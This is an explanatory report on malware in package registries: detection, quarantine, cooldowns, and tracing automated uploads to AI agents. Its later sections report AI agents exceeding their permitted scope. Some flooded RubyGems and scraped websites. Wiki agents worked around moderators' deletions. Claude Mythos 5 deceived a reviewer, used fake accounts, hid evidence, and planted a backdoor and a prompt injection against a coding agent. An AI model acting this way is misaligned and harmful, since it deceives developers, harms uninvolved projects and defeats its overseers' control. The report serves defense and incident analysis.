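Ordinary test sets also leave out attackers' efforts to avoid detection. When Montaruli and colleagues disguised the malicious test packages without changing what they did, recall fell from 95% to 24%. Training on disguised examples raised it to 87%. The same training helped much less on the live feed. It added six disguised packages to the 59 the detector already caught, and slightly reduced detection of undisguised ones.

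### Detectors that use large language models

A large language model (LLM) can read a package's code and explain what looks wrong, while an older detector may only give a score. The same base rate applies to both. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which LLMs produced frequent false positives and gave different answers when asked again. It also cites a study that found LLMs could identify threats but needed their sensitivity adjusted.

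*MalGuard* (2025) raises a further objection, that sending every PyPI package to a commercial LLM would be expensive, and examines whether simpler machine-learning models can do as well. Newer models have since replaced those tested in the early studies, so the old error rates and costs may no longer hold.

PyGuard's developers ran it on PyPI from March to June 2024 and checked each package it flagged by hand before reporting it. They reported 219 packages, and PyPI confirmed and removed all of them. That 100% confirmation rate reflects the detector and its human reviewers together, and doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewers discarded.

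A registry could run a cheap detector on every package and use an LLM to check only the ones it flags. In the worked example, the LLM would read about 15 packages a day instead of 1,000. If it also flagged 90% of the malicious packages among them and 5% of the harmless ones, the registry's staff would receive about five packages a day, 90% of them malicious. The two steps together would catch 86% of malware, compared with 95% for the first detector alone. This works only if the LLM doesn't make the same mistakes as the first detector.

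### When a flood arrives

If 2,000 malicious packages are added to the 1,000 ordinary uploads in the worked example, a detector with the same 95% recall and 1% false-positive rate correctly flags about 1,905 packages and still wrongly flags about 10. Precision exceeds 99%, but the number of alerts rises from 15 to about 1,915. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 32 hours instead of 15 minutes, so the limit becomes how many alerts the staff can review.

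Deleting everything the detector flags would save time but also remove the ten harmless packages, as many as on an ordinary day. Grouping similar flagged packages can save time without removing harmless ones. Montaruli and colleagues traced the malicious packages their detector caught at the 0.1% setting to 22 campaigns. The packages in each campaign had nearly identical code and were usually published within a few days of each other. A reviewer could examine a few packages from each group and look separately at any that don't fit.

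The similarity also makes a detector's average recall a poor guide, because the detector may catch nearly all of a flood or nearly none, depending on whether it recognises the shared code. For the token-farming packages, AWS needed a new rule that looked for cloned code, predictable names and circular dependencies. It deployed the rule on 24 October 2025 and had confirmed the pattern by 8 November.

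A flood can also change which alerts a registry counts as correct. If a detector had flagged every package in the RubyGems flood, only about a quarter would have counted as malicious, but the registry would still have wanted to remove the rest. A registry that counts alerts about junk as false alarms may tune its detector to ignore the packages that take up most of its staff's time.

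## Scanning, quarantine and delayed installation after an upload

A scanner's alert protects users only once the registry acts on it. On PyPI, most scanning happens outside the registry. Security companies and researchers read the public feed of new releases, run their own detectors and report what they find. Montaruli and colleagues, for example, reported 346 malicious Python packages. Chainguard, a security company, spoke to PyPI's administrators and contributors for *Hunting malware on package repositories* and concluded that detection tools produced too many false alarms for a registry to run them automatically. Outside researchers can discard false alarms before reporting, which leaves less for PyPI's small staff to check.

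### How PyPI quarantines a project

PyPI used to take malware reports by email. Since March 2024, any logged-in user has been able to file one from a button on the project's page, with a link to the suspicious lines of code, according to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024). Selected researchers, whom PyPI calls Observers, can also submit reports directly from their own software.

PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a reversible step that administrators have used since August 2024. Before then, they could respond to a suspect project only by deleting it, which is almost impossible to undo. A quarantined project disappears from the index that installers read, and its owner can't change it. An administrator then decides whether to restore or delete it, often from a phone at night or on a weekend.

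By the end of 2024, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored one. That project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner corrected it after PyPI contacted them.

PyPI also proposed an automatic quarantine for times when no administrator is awake. It would be triggered by two reports, at least one of them from an Observer. Reports from ordinary users alone would never suffice, so someone could not quarantine a rival's project by creating a hundred fake accounts. PyPI has since introduced automatic quarantine, giving extra weight to reports from trusted reporters, but its published descriptions don't give the final thresholds.

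A mistaken quarantine can do a lot of damage because it covers every release of a project, including old, harmless ones. PyPI accepted this because most malicious projects are new and have a single release. The damage is much greater for an established project. For example, users install LiteLLM, one of the packages attackers hijacked in 2026, about 1,700 times a minute.

### RubyGems, npm and agent skills

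RubyGems does more of its own detection. According to Haught, its systems find most of the malicious packages it removes, typically before an outsider reports them. But insiders and outsiders are not clearly separate. The security company Mend.io writes in *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* that its monitoring product flagged the first 120 or so packages of the May 2026 flood. Maciej Mensfeld, who works for Mend.io and is also on RubyGems' security team, removed them. Mend.io adds that its product generates most of the malware reports RubyGems receives.

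This arrangement dealt quickly with the first batch but could not prevent the second. Mensfeld found and fixed the flaw that let the agents create so many accounts, but they used it to create many more before RubyGems deployed the fix.

After removing malware, npm can put a "security holding" package under the same name so that nobody else can claim it. Churilov found 13 of these placeholders among the package names that AI models suggested. A user or agent that installs one of those 13 gets the placeholder instead of malware. The equivalent packages on PyPI were gone, although administrators often ban a name when they delete a malicious project.

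Registries of agent skills have an additional problem, because a skill can tell an agent to fetch a package each time it runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) discusses a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which the skill never changed but the package it fetched became malicious later. Scanning the skill at upload could not have caught this, because the malicious code did not exist yet. Skill authors can keep agents from fetching later releases this way by specifying exact package versions.

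### How long malicious packages stay up

The table gives times for several well-known cases.

| Package or attack | Upload to first report | First report to quarantine | Total time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlflow-ui, PyPI, July 2026 | Not known | Not known | 18 minutes |
| LiteLLM, PyPI, March 2026 | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx, PyPI, March 2026 | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min |
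| chalk and debug, npm, September 2025 | Not known | Not known | About 2 hours |
| s1ngularity, npm, 2025 | Not known | Not known | About 4 hours |

The LiteLLM and telnyx times come from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the chalk and debug time from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, and the s1ngularity time from Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026).

In both cases for which PyPI gave a breakdown, about half the time between upload and quarantine passed before anyone filed a report. Even if PyPI had acted on the first report immediately, the malware would have been available for more than an hour. PyPI quarantined telnyx automatically, but this took 45 minutes longer after the first report than the LiteLLM quarantine did. The system may have been waiting for enough trusted reports.

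Malicious packages used to stay on registries far longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that the packages it studied, published between 2015 and 2019, were available for an average of 209 days before public disclosure, with a median of 67. As of August 2019, none of PyPI, npm and RubyGems claimed to review or analyse uploads, according to *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020). By 2024, reported malware spent hours or minutes on PyPI, down from days or months, according to PyPI's *Safety and security engineer year in review* (2024). In 2025, the slowest cases took four days after the malware was reported.

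These figures cover only malware that somebody found. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Obscure packages like this one can last much longer than hijacked popular ones, because fewer people are likely to notice the malware.

Copies can also outlive a removal, as they did on PyPI's mirrors. The Go programming language has no registry for package uploads. Authors keep their code on hosts such as GitHub, and a proxy server stores copies for installers. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) tracked a malicious campaign and found that the proxy could still serve packages after their GitHub repositories disappeared. At least 1,577 malicious items had entered the proxy before their repositories disappeared. A registry therefore needs to tell the operators of mirrors and proxies about each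 removal. Users who installed the package still have to delete it and replace any credentials it could have read.

### What review before publication would cost

PyPI rejects some files before publication, such as those that break its format rules. Checking whether code is safe is much harder, and PyPI has far too few staff to read every release.

Software could do most of the reading. The detector PyGuard took an average of 34 seconds per package in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, so one machine running all day could scan about 2,500 packages, roughly the number PyPI received daily in spring 2025. People would still have to judge the packages it flagged. At its 1% setting, Montaruli and colleagues' detector would have held back about 26 releases a day, most of them harmless. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than four hours a day, and some malware would still get through.

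A registry with a few paid reviewers could manage this. PyPI has only one safety engineer, and the work would take up more than half of that engineer's day. Harmless releases would also have to wait whenever the engineer was away.

Linux distributions, which package software for a whole operating system, review software before distributing it. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) explains that a new version of a program reaches users of Fedora or Homebrew (a similar service for Macs) only after a distribution maintainer has updated the package and it has passed a build process. Debian uploads enter a branch called "unstable" and normally wait two to ten days before moving to the "testing" branch. Unlike PyPI, which accepts work from almost anyone, these projects choose which software to carry.

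Review can still fail against a patient attacker. Whoever planted the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, first spent a long time winning its maintainer's trust (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*).

### Cooldowns

Users can get some of the benefit of review without the registry's help by setting a cooldown, which makes an installer or update tool ignore releases younger than a certain age. This gives others time to find malware first. Without a cooldown, many users install new releases soon after they come out. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

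Most of the tools in the table added cooldowns in 2025 or 2026. Dependabot is GitHub's service for proposing updates to a project's dependencies.

| Tool | Cooldown | Does the user have to set it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 3 days | No, since July 2026 |
| pnpm 11 (JavaScript) | 1 day | No |
| VS Code extensions, automatic updates | 2 hours | No |
| Snyk, automatic upgrade proposals | 21 days | No, and the user can't change it |
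| npm, Yarn, Bun (JavaScript) | User's choice | Yes |
| pip, uv, Poetry (Python) | User's choice | Yes |
| Bundler (Ruby) | User's choice | Yes |
| Go, Composer (PHP) | None yet; under discussion | Not applicable |

A default matters because few people change settings. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub repositories that used Dependabot between July 2025 and April 2026, when its cooldown was still optional. Only 135, or 9%, had adopted it at some point. Of the projects that set a general delay, 64% chose seven days, possibly because zizmor, a tool that checks for insecure settings, warns about shorter delays.

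The main drawback of a cooldown is that it also delays fixes. Dependabot therefore still proposes security updates immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). PyPI recommends that people who use cooldowns also scan for known vulnerabilities, so that they notice when they need a fix before the cooldown ends.

A strict cooldown refuses every release that is too young, while a loose one accepts a young release if no older one fits. According to *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), pnpm's one-day default is loose, but a cooldown that the user sets explicitly is strict in recent versions. The difference matters most for brand-new packages such as mlflow-ui, which a loose cooldown doesn't keep out because they have no older release to fall back on.

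### How much exposure a delay removes

If a malicious release stays on the registry for T hours, a user with a strict cooldown of d hours can install it for only T − d hours, or not at all if d is larger than T. The compromised LiteLLM releases were available for about two and a half hours, so a user with a one-day cooldown could not have installed them. If a release stayed up for 60 hours, a user with a one-day cooldown could install it for 36 hours, and a user with a three-day cooldown could not install it at all.

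Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The longest known time was two and a half days, and the removal time of one release is unknown.

| Strict cooldown | Releases kept out, of 41 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 88% |
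| 3 days | 40 | 98% |
| 7 days | 40 | 98% |

The three-day row follows from the longest known removal time. In this sample, the first day of a cooldown provides most of the benefit, and extending the cooldown from three days to seven adds nothing. This supports GitHub's choice of three days for Dependabot.

How much a user gains from a cooldown also depends on how often they install new versions. Without a cooldown, a build that fetches the newest version every hour would almost certainly pick up a release that was online for 3.1 hours, while a team that updates once a day at a random time would have about a 13% chance of picking it up.

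The sample consists of documented attacks on existing packages, many of them popular, where people tend to notice problems quickly. A cooldown helps less against malware that goes unnoticed for longer. For a package that stayed up for 67 days, the median in the 2015–2019 data, a seven-day cooldown would have removed only about a tenth of the exposure. Datadog also expects attackers to respond by making malware stay inactive until the cooldown has passed.

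### If everybody waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns protect careful users by leaving people who haven't set one to install malware first. The harm to those people alerts the rest. If everyone waited a week, the argument goes, the malware would be discovered a week later.

Defenders of cooldowns reply that scanners read the registry's feed and examine new releases whether or not any ordinary user has installed them. The mlflow-ui case supports this, because PyPI quarantined the package before any ordinary user is known to have installed it. So does the fact that RubyGems finds most malware before outsiders report it.

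But scanners don't always find malware first. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from "concerned users", some of whom may have noticed the malware only because they had installed it. The removal times in the worked example also come from a period when few people used cooldowns. If most users waited, malware that scanners miss would probably take longer to find, so a one-day cooldown would keep out less than 88% of malicious releases. The objection weakens the case for cooldowns but doesn't defeat it.

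The free-rider essay proposes that registries instead hold every new release in an upload queue for a few days. During that time, scanners could examine the release, volunteers could test it, and the registry would notify the project's maintainers. The notice would be especially useful when an attacker had stolen a maintainer's credentials, because the real maintainers would learn of a release none of them had made.

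A queue would also protect people who never change their settings and people who install a package outside the project where they configured a cooldown. It would cost far less than full review because no person would have to review each release. The registry would still need staff to let urgent security fixes through, and attackers would have a reason to disguise malware as an urgent fix. The essay suggests funding this work by charging companies for faster review.

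The Ruby server gem.coop is testing a delay on new packages. Users who choose its cooldown address don't see them for 48 hours, and they don't need to change their installer. Because the delay is optional, the test doesn't show how a queue for everyone would work.

### Protecting scanners and documentation builders

To find malware before users install it, scanners must process new packages as they arrive, which makes the scanners the malware's first target. Some scanners only read a package's files. Others install the package to see what it does, which usually triggers the malware. Of the malicious packages that PyGuard's developers reported, 94.4% attacked during installation.

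In the PyPI incident, one company's scanner held real credentials when it ran the Claude model's package. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) lists three rules that the security company StepSecurity follows to avoid this. StepSecurity runs each package in a fresh, isolated environment (a sandbox) that it destroys afterwards, keeps all useful credentials out of the sandbox, and records every network connection, program and file that the package uses. The company sells the monitoring software it recommends, but the first two rules don't depend on any product.

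The rules address different failures. Destroying the sandbox removes anything the malware leaves behind, but doesn't recover a password that the malware has sent elsewhere. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox leaves the malware no password to send. Monitoring shows investigators where the malware tried to connect, and a scanner can block the connection while still recording the attempt. But blocking can limit what the scanner learns, because malware that can't reach its server may not download the next part of the attack.

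Documentation builders need the same protection, even though they don't scan for malware. A builder may have to run a package's code to produce its documentation, and operators may overlook the risk that this code is hostile. The builder should have no key that can publish packages or change the website, and a separate system should check and publish the finished pages.

A builder can also have much tighter network limits than a scanner, because it usually needs only the package and its dependencies. If RubyDoc.info's builder had been able to connect only to the registry, the agents could not have fetched council pages through it.

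## Recognising agent activity and tracing it to an operator

When packages flooded RubyGems in May 2026, its staff soon recognised that software was behind the accounts. SecurityWeek reported at the time that bots had pushed more than 500 junk packages. But none of the explanations Socket offered that month involved an AI agent, and outsiders did not name OpenAI until September.

A platform that investigates suspicious accounts has to find out whether software is operating them, whether that software is an AI agent, and who runs the agent. Good evidence on one question can be useless on the others. For example, an ordinary release script is automated but doesn't use AI, and a platform may be sure it is dealing with an agent without knowing whom to contact.

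### Is the account automated?

Speed is the simplest sign of agent activity. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents sent 83 packages to RubyGems over three hours on 18 June, or about one every two minutes.

Package names can give more precise timing. Kitts and colleagues list five packages from the May flood whose names begin with "chatoaitest" and end in ten-digit numbers. If these numbers are Unix timestamps, which count seconds since the start of 1970, they run from 02:23:50 to 02:24:23 UTC on 12 May. Software apparently generated all five names within 33 seconds.

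Shared features can link accounts that look harmless individually. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* describes thousands of accounts pushing tens of thousands of packages. Even that package count, which is probably too high, averages only about ten packages per account. Socket linked the accounts through their packages, which contained the same kind of scraped data, had rising version numbers and included hardcoded registry credentials.

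Honest publishers can look similar. A large project may release dozens of related packages in a few minutes, and more than a fifth of file uploads to PyPI in 2025 came from automated workflows. A company's security team opened the 254 inbox.ru accounts on PyPI that had looked like preparation for an attack.

A website can also examine the visitor's browser and connection. Common signs of automation include a browser running without a screen, a network address in a data centre, and pointer movements too straight or too fast for a human hand. Some human visitors show these signs too, such as developers who work on rented cloud machines.

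Such checks also miss many agents. In Song and colleagues' CAPTCHA test, the three strongest agents passed 24% to 45% of the time, even when they had to move or click plausibly.

Network addresses are less useful when an agent sends its requests through somebody else's service. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, found OpenAI agents doing this when it traced their activity across 55 websites. In the RubyGems case, the London councils' sites received requests from RubyDoc.info's servers, so anyone relying on the councils' logs alone would have identified the wrong organisation.

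### Is an AI agent driving it?

Unlike a simple script, which repeats the same steps until they fail, an agent can read an error message and try something else. The clearest example is DseWiki, the German wiki that OpenAI agents used as a message board. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents made more than 15,000 edits there. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that an agent also noticed that moderators were deleting pages alphabetically, and that one created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so it would last longer.

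A person could have thought of that trick, but adaptation is stronger evidence of AI when it happens within minutes, at all hours and across many accounts, because a small group of people would struggle to keep that up.

The five "chatoaitest" names on RubyGems are a weaker sign of the same kind. Each appears to contain the abbreviation of a different version-control system, software that tracks changes to code. Something was trying alternatives one after another, but it could have been a programmer's script.

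Developers train AI-authorship classifiers on examples of human and AI writing, and the classifiers score new text by which group it resembles. Kitts and colleagues ran some of the RubyGems packages through one such classifier, Pangram, which rated them 100% AI-generated. The researchers treat this as evidence of an agent swarm, though not of OpenAI's involvement.

A rating of 100% from Pangram doesn't mean the classifier is certain to be right. To judge the result, investigators would need to know how often it gives the same rating to Ruby packages written by people. Code also leaves less room for personal style than prose does.

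Even a result that correctly identifies who wrote the code doesn't establish who published it. A person can publish a chatbot's code under their own account, and an agent can publish text written by people, as the RubyGems agents did when they put council web pages into packages.

Agents sometimes identify themselves. Fortune reported that roughly half the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". A filter for such names would have missed the other half. On a registry, a filter for "oai" would also flag legitimate uploads, because OAI is also short for the Open Archives Initiative, whose protocol lets libraries share catalogue records.

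An account without such a name may still belong to an AI agent. Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI as "skydev-mirror-7719", according to Hakan (2026) in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, and nothing in that name suggests Anthropic or AI.

### Why "made by AI" is a weak reason for removal

Suppose that a registry receives 1,000 new packages, 10 of them malicious, and that AI wrote 90% of the malicious packages and 60% of the harmless ones. The malicious share is close to the estimate for new PyPI projects, and the other figures are assumptions.

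A classifier that identified AI-written packages without error would flag 603 packages, of which 9 (1.5%) were malicious. That is only slightly more than the 1% the registry would find by picking packages at random. If the registry deleted everything flagged, it would remove 594 harmless packages and miss one malicious one. If AI had written only 5% of the harmless packages, about 15% of the flagged ones would be malicious. AI authorship therefore becomes a weaker sign of malice as more honest programmers use AI.

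Knowing that an agent is at work helps a service choose a response. A registry that suspects many copies of one agent can freeze all the linked accounts together, since the copies may share what they learn from each suspension. DseWiki's moderators might have hidden every affected page at once if they had known that whoever wrote the pages was watching the deletions and planning around them.

The registry can also ask AI companies whether the agent is theirs. This would be pointless with a criminal's script, but if the agent came from a company's test that had gone wrong, the company could quickly stop it.

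### Tying the RubyGems uploads to OpenAI

An agent's operator may not be the developer of its model. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, was running Claude Mythos 5 in its own test when the model took unauthorised actions on the internet. Identifying the model would have led investigators to Anthropic, which would then have had to work out which customer or partner was using it.

In the RubyGems case, OpenAI both developed and operated the agents. Kitts and colleagues credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller with first discovering that agents had probably uploaded packages there. They then drew their own evidence from the public packages. The table shows how strongly each of their clues, and OpenAI's later confirmation, indicates that the agents were OpenAI's.

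| Clue | How easily could an impostor fake it? | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of package names contain "oai" | Very easily, because the publisher chooses the name | Weak |
| Fifteen packages give "oai" as the author | Very easily, because the publisher fills in the field | Weak |
| One package gives openaixyz65947@gmail.com as a contact | Easily, because anyone can open or invent such an address | Weak |
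| Pangram rated a sample as AI-generated | Easily, with any company's AI model | Very weak; somewhat better as evidence of AI |
| 1,397 packages mention r.jina.ai, which the wiki agents used heavily | Easily, because it is a public service that turns web pages into text for AI models | Weak alone, moderate with other clues |
| Many packages mention example.com, which the wiki agents used for test posts | Very easily, and programmers everywhere use this address in tests | Very weak |
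| The June packages sought 49 of the same files as the wiki agents | Only by copying the wiki agents' targets before anyone had publicly exposed them | Strong |
| OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement | Not at all, short of a false admission by OpenAI | Very strong |

The hundreds of "oai" names count as only one piece of evidence, because one person could have produced them all with a single script. They are still some evidence of a link to OpenAI, since an impostor in May would have needed a reason to frame the company and would then have had to wait four months for anyone to notice.

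Willison finds the shared targets and methods most convincing, since OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. But the 49 shared files link the wiki agents only to the June uploads. The May agents, which sent more than 2,000 packages, sought different files, mostly from British local government. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as calling these files "very similar in character" to the wiki agents' targets. Before OpenAI's confirmation, the case was therefore stronger for the 83 June packages than for the May uploads that closed sign-ups.

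Kitts and colleagues also found links to an incident inside OpenAI, in which agents hacking the company's infrastructure used Ruby packages against its installation of Artifactory, a program that stores packages. The first message-board post there dates from 12 May, during the flood. An outsider would find it hard to fake activity inside OpenAI's systems, though the matching date could be a coincidence.

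Constantin calls the evidence circumstantial, as do the researchers. RubyGems said it could not tell who had written the packages. A registry sees account details and uploads, while the operator has the agent's full record, so usually only the operator can give a firm answer.

The clues are less reliable now that the researchers have published them, because anyone who wants OpenAI to be blamed for a future flood can use "oai" names, r.jina.ai and a list of files from the wiki.

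### Finding the package that Anthropic did not name

In the PyPI case, outsiders knew the operator and had to find the package. Anthropic said in July that the package had been available for about an hour and had run on 15 systems, but didn't give its name or the date. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026), Anthropic said only that its incidents dated back as far as April.

About 120 days passed between the start of April and Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July. If PyPI received two to six malicious packages a day, as the 2025 counts suggest, there were roughly 240 to 720 candidates. One person could check that many against the details Anthropic had given.

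Someone called Boyd found the package, mlflow-ui. On 6 September he posted a document naming it in Swarmchasers, an online group that Wiedermann-Möller had set up to look for traces of AI agents. He said he had written the document about a month earlier. When Hakan asked how he had found the package, he answered, "With the help of A.I."

Hakan then checked the claim against two public sources. A database of PyPI downloads showed that the installer pip had fetched mlflow-ui 19 times on 18 July. PyPI's change log listed the account's name and showed that the project was created at 11:27 UTC that day and quarantined within 18 minutes.

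| Clue | How easily could someone fake it? | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 19 downloads, against Anthropic's 15 systems | Anyone could raise the number by downloading the package, but nobody outside could lower it | Moderate, because the numbers are close but measure different things |
| Creation and quarantine times in the change log | Hard to fake, because PyPI writes the entries | Moderate, because other malicious packages also disappear within an hour |
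| A name that imitates a popular package | Easily, and many attackers do it | Weak |

A coincidental match was a bigger risk here than forgery. Nobody could have planted a matching package after reading Anthropic's account, because the log would have shown a later date. But another malicious package might have been online for a similarly short time and had similarly few downloads. Hakan writes that Boyd turned out to be right, and that the method works only for someone who already has an idea of what to look for.

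Leaving out the name therefore hid the package for only a few weeks, and it meant that companies that read the July account could not search their own systems for mlflow-ui. An AI company that reports an upload to a public registry should name the package unless people can still install it.

### When the AI companies told the platforms

Anthropic found the PyPI upload six days after publication and notified the affected organisations three days later. It's unclear whether they included PyPI, which had quarantined the package long before.

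OpenAI had reportedly not told RubyGems of its involvement by 11 September, four months after the flood. By contrast, OpenAI says it investigated the Hugging Face break-in immediately and disclosed it the next day. According to eSecurity Planet, the company treated the break-in as a traditional security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others, but classed the wiki episode as misalignment.

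That distinction is a poor guide to who needs a warning, though it may help a company organise its research. DseWiki's moderators had thousands of edits to clean up, regardless of what OpenAI called the cause. Fortune reported that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or entities tied to known OpenAI web addresses visited the wiki. This suggests that OpenAI found the agents before the public did and may have stopped them, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

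Junk uploads may also come late in a company's review. OpenAI told ITPro that it was prioritising cases by the type and severity of their effect on others, and was also examining "lower-severity abuse such as spam-like activity" (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). That order makes sense for a company with many cases to investigate, but spam can force a registry with a few staff to close sign-ups for days.

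The number of reported cases grew quickly in the autumn. On 9 September, researchers reported OpenAI agents on at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*). Asymmetric's list of 55 sites, published on 28 September, covers March to 20 September and includes the FBI's crime data site and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data the agents collected there was public, but Asymmetric also found attempts to create accounts.

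By 1 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The company was searching about 50 petabytes of data and expected the work to take months.

Platforms could shorten such searches. A registry, for example, could give OpenAI a package name, an account name and an upload time to search for. This would require a contact at each AI company who can search its records and answer within hours. The registry would also have to decide how much account data to share, since some of the accounts might belong to ordinary users.

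### Shared indicators and reporting rules

Security teams already exchange indicators, details that help others recognise the same threat. OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026) is an entry for oaicx2721076, one of the RubyGems packages with "oai" in its name. The entry is based on a report from the security company ReversingLabs.

OSV published its entry for the package on 7 July, eight weeks after the main flood. By then the entry could help people who kept copies of the package, but it was too late to help RubyGems respond. Each entry also covers only one package, and agents can easily publish another under a new name. Checking for shared patterns, such as a common retrieval method or list of targets, would catch more of these packages but also cause more false alarms.

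Both companies announced changes in the weeks after the incidents became public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a new classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to monitor their runs continuously and stop any run that exceeds its permitted scope.

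These measures could prevent uploads or cut them short, but the post sets no rule for notifying an outside service when the measures fail. It asks testers to alert a human, but does not mention notifying the registry or website that the model reached.

OpenAI followed on 16 September with a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Other platforms can learn what to look for from public reports, but a registry that is being flooded needs a private message much sooner, with the account names and confirmation that the operator has stopped the agents.

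Such a message can't replace the registry's own detection, since PyPI quarantined mlflow-ui days before Anthropic knew about it. But the quarantine left Mythos 5 running. Anthropic could have ended the session if PyPI had called, but PyPI couldn't tell from the account name whom to call.

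## Code hosts' rules for agent accounts and contributions

GitHub, the largest code host, requires a responsible person behind every account. Under its current terms of service, in force since 27 April 2026, only a human may create an account. Software can use an account if a person opens it and takes responsibility for it.

### Who may hold an account

GitHub calls an account that performs only automated tasks a machine account. An individual must set it up, accept the terms on its behalf and provide a valid email address. Several people may direct it, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Each person or company may have one free personal account and one free machine account. Someone running ten agents therefore can't give each a free account, though the terms set no such limit on paid accounts.

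These rules make someone responsible but don't necessarily reveal who. Individuals with free accounts don't have to give their real names. If an agent signs up by itself, no person has accepted the terms. GitHub defines a user to include anyone who directs the use of an account, which may help it hold the agent's operator responsible, but it still has to find the operator.

An installed app has no password and doesn't log in as a user. A repository owner installs it, chooses which repositories it can reach and grants it specific permissions, such as reading code or writing comments. GitHub labels its activity "bot".

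| Identity | Who sets it up | Where it can propose changes | How a maintainer can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account | A person, for their own use | Any public repository open to outside changes | Block the account |
| Machine account | A person who answers for it | Any public repository open to outside changes | Block the account |
| Installed app | Its developer registers it, and a repository owner installs it | Repositories where an owner has installed it | Uninstall it |
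| GitHub's coding agent | GitHub runs it, and a user with access gives it a task | The repository where the user assigned the task | Switch it off for the repository |

The code host GitLab offers service accounts for software. According to its documentation, an administrator or group owner creates these accounts, which can't be used to sign in through the website. For some of its AI agents, GitLab also links the service account to the user who made the request, so the agent can access only what both the account and the user can access.

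### One change by a hosted agent

GitHub launched a coding agent in May 2025 and now calls it Copilot cloud agent. According to the launch documentation, the agent accepts tasks, such as fixing a reported bug, only from people with write access, meaning permission to change the repository. It works in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers, behind a firewall that limits which internet addresses it can reach, and saves its work to a separate branch.

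The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. The pull request appears under Copilot's name, and the saved changes list the person who asked for them as co-author. The agent can't approve or merge its own work. Where a project requires an approving review, the requester's approval doesn't count, so someone else has to approve the change. At launch, someone with write access also had to allow the project's build workflows to run on the pull request.

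A maintainer who finds a fault in such a change can see who to ask about it. But in a project that doesn't require reviews, the requester can merge the change without anyone else's approval. These limits apply only to GitHub's own agent. An agent that runs on someone's computer and signs in to an ordinary account can propose changes wherever a person could.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the myNetwork project

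In July 2026, the AI model Mythos 5 used GitHub accounts it had created to pressure a real maintainer to accept malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running the model on a capture-the-flag exercise. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. The model wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by tampering with myNetwork, an open-source project whose maintainer had no connection to the test.

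Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's August 2026 incident report adds one such run, out of 35, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes the most serious case, a 34-hour attempt to backdoor the open-source project myNetwork.

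SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes a pull request from someone the maintainer didn't know. The pull request fixed a real bug but also contained a hidden program for installing malware. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, noticed the program and posted a warning under the pull request.

The account replied that it had left the code in by accident after private testing. It rewrote the branch's history to remove the evidence and kept asking the maintainer to merge the change. "I don't think your warning is fair", the model wrote (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The model then joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a myNetwork user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong.

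Demir didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent, and the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in a sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

The model also tried approaches that avoided public review. It emailed the maintainer while posing as a human user, and some of its emails to developers contained malicious downloads. On another project by the same developer, it opened an issue (a public report of a bug or request) containing hidden instructions for the developer's coding agent. Demir found that issue too.

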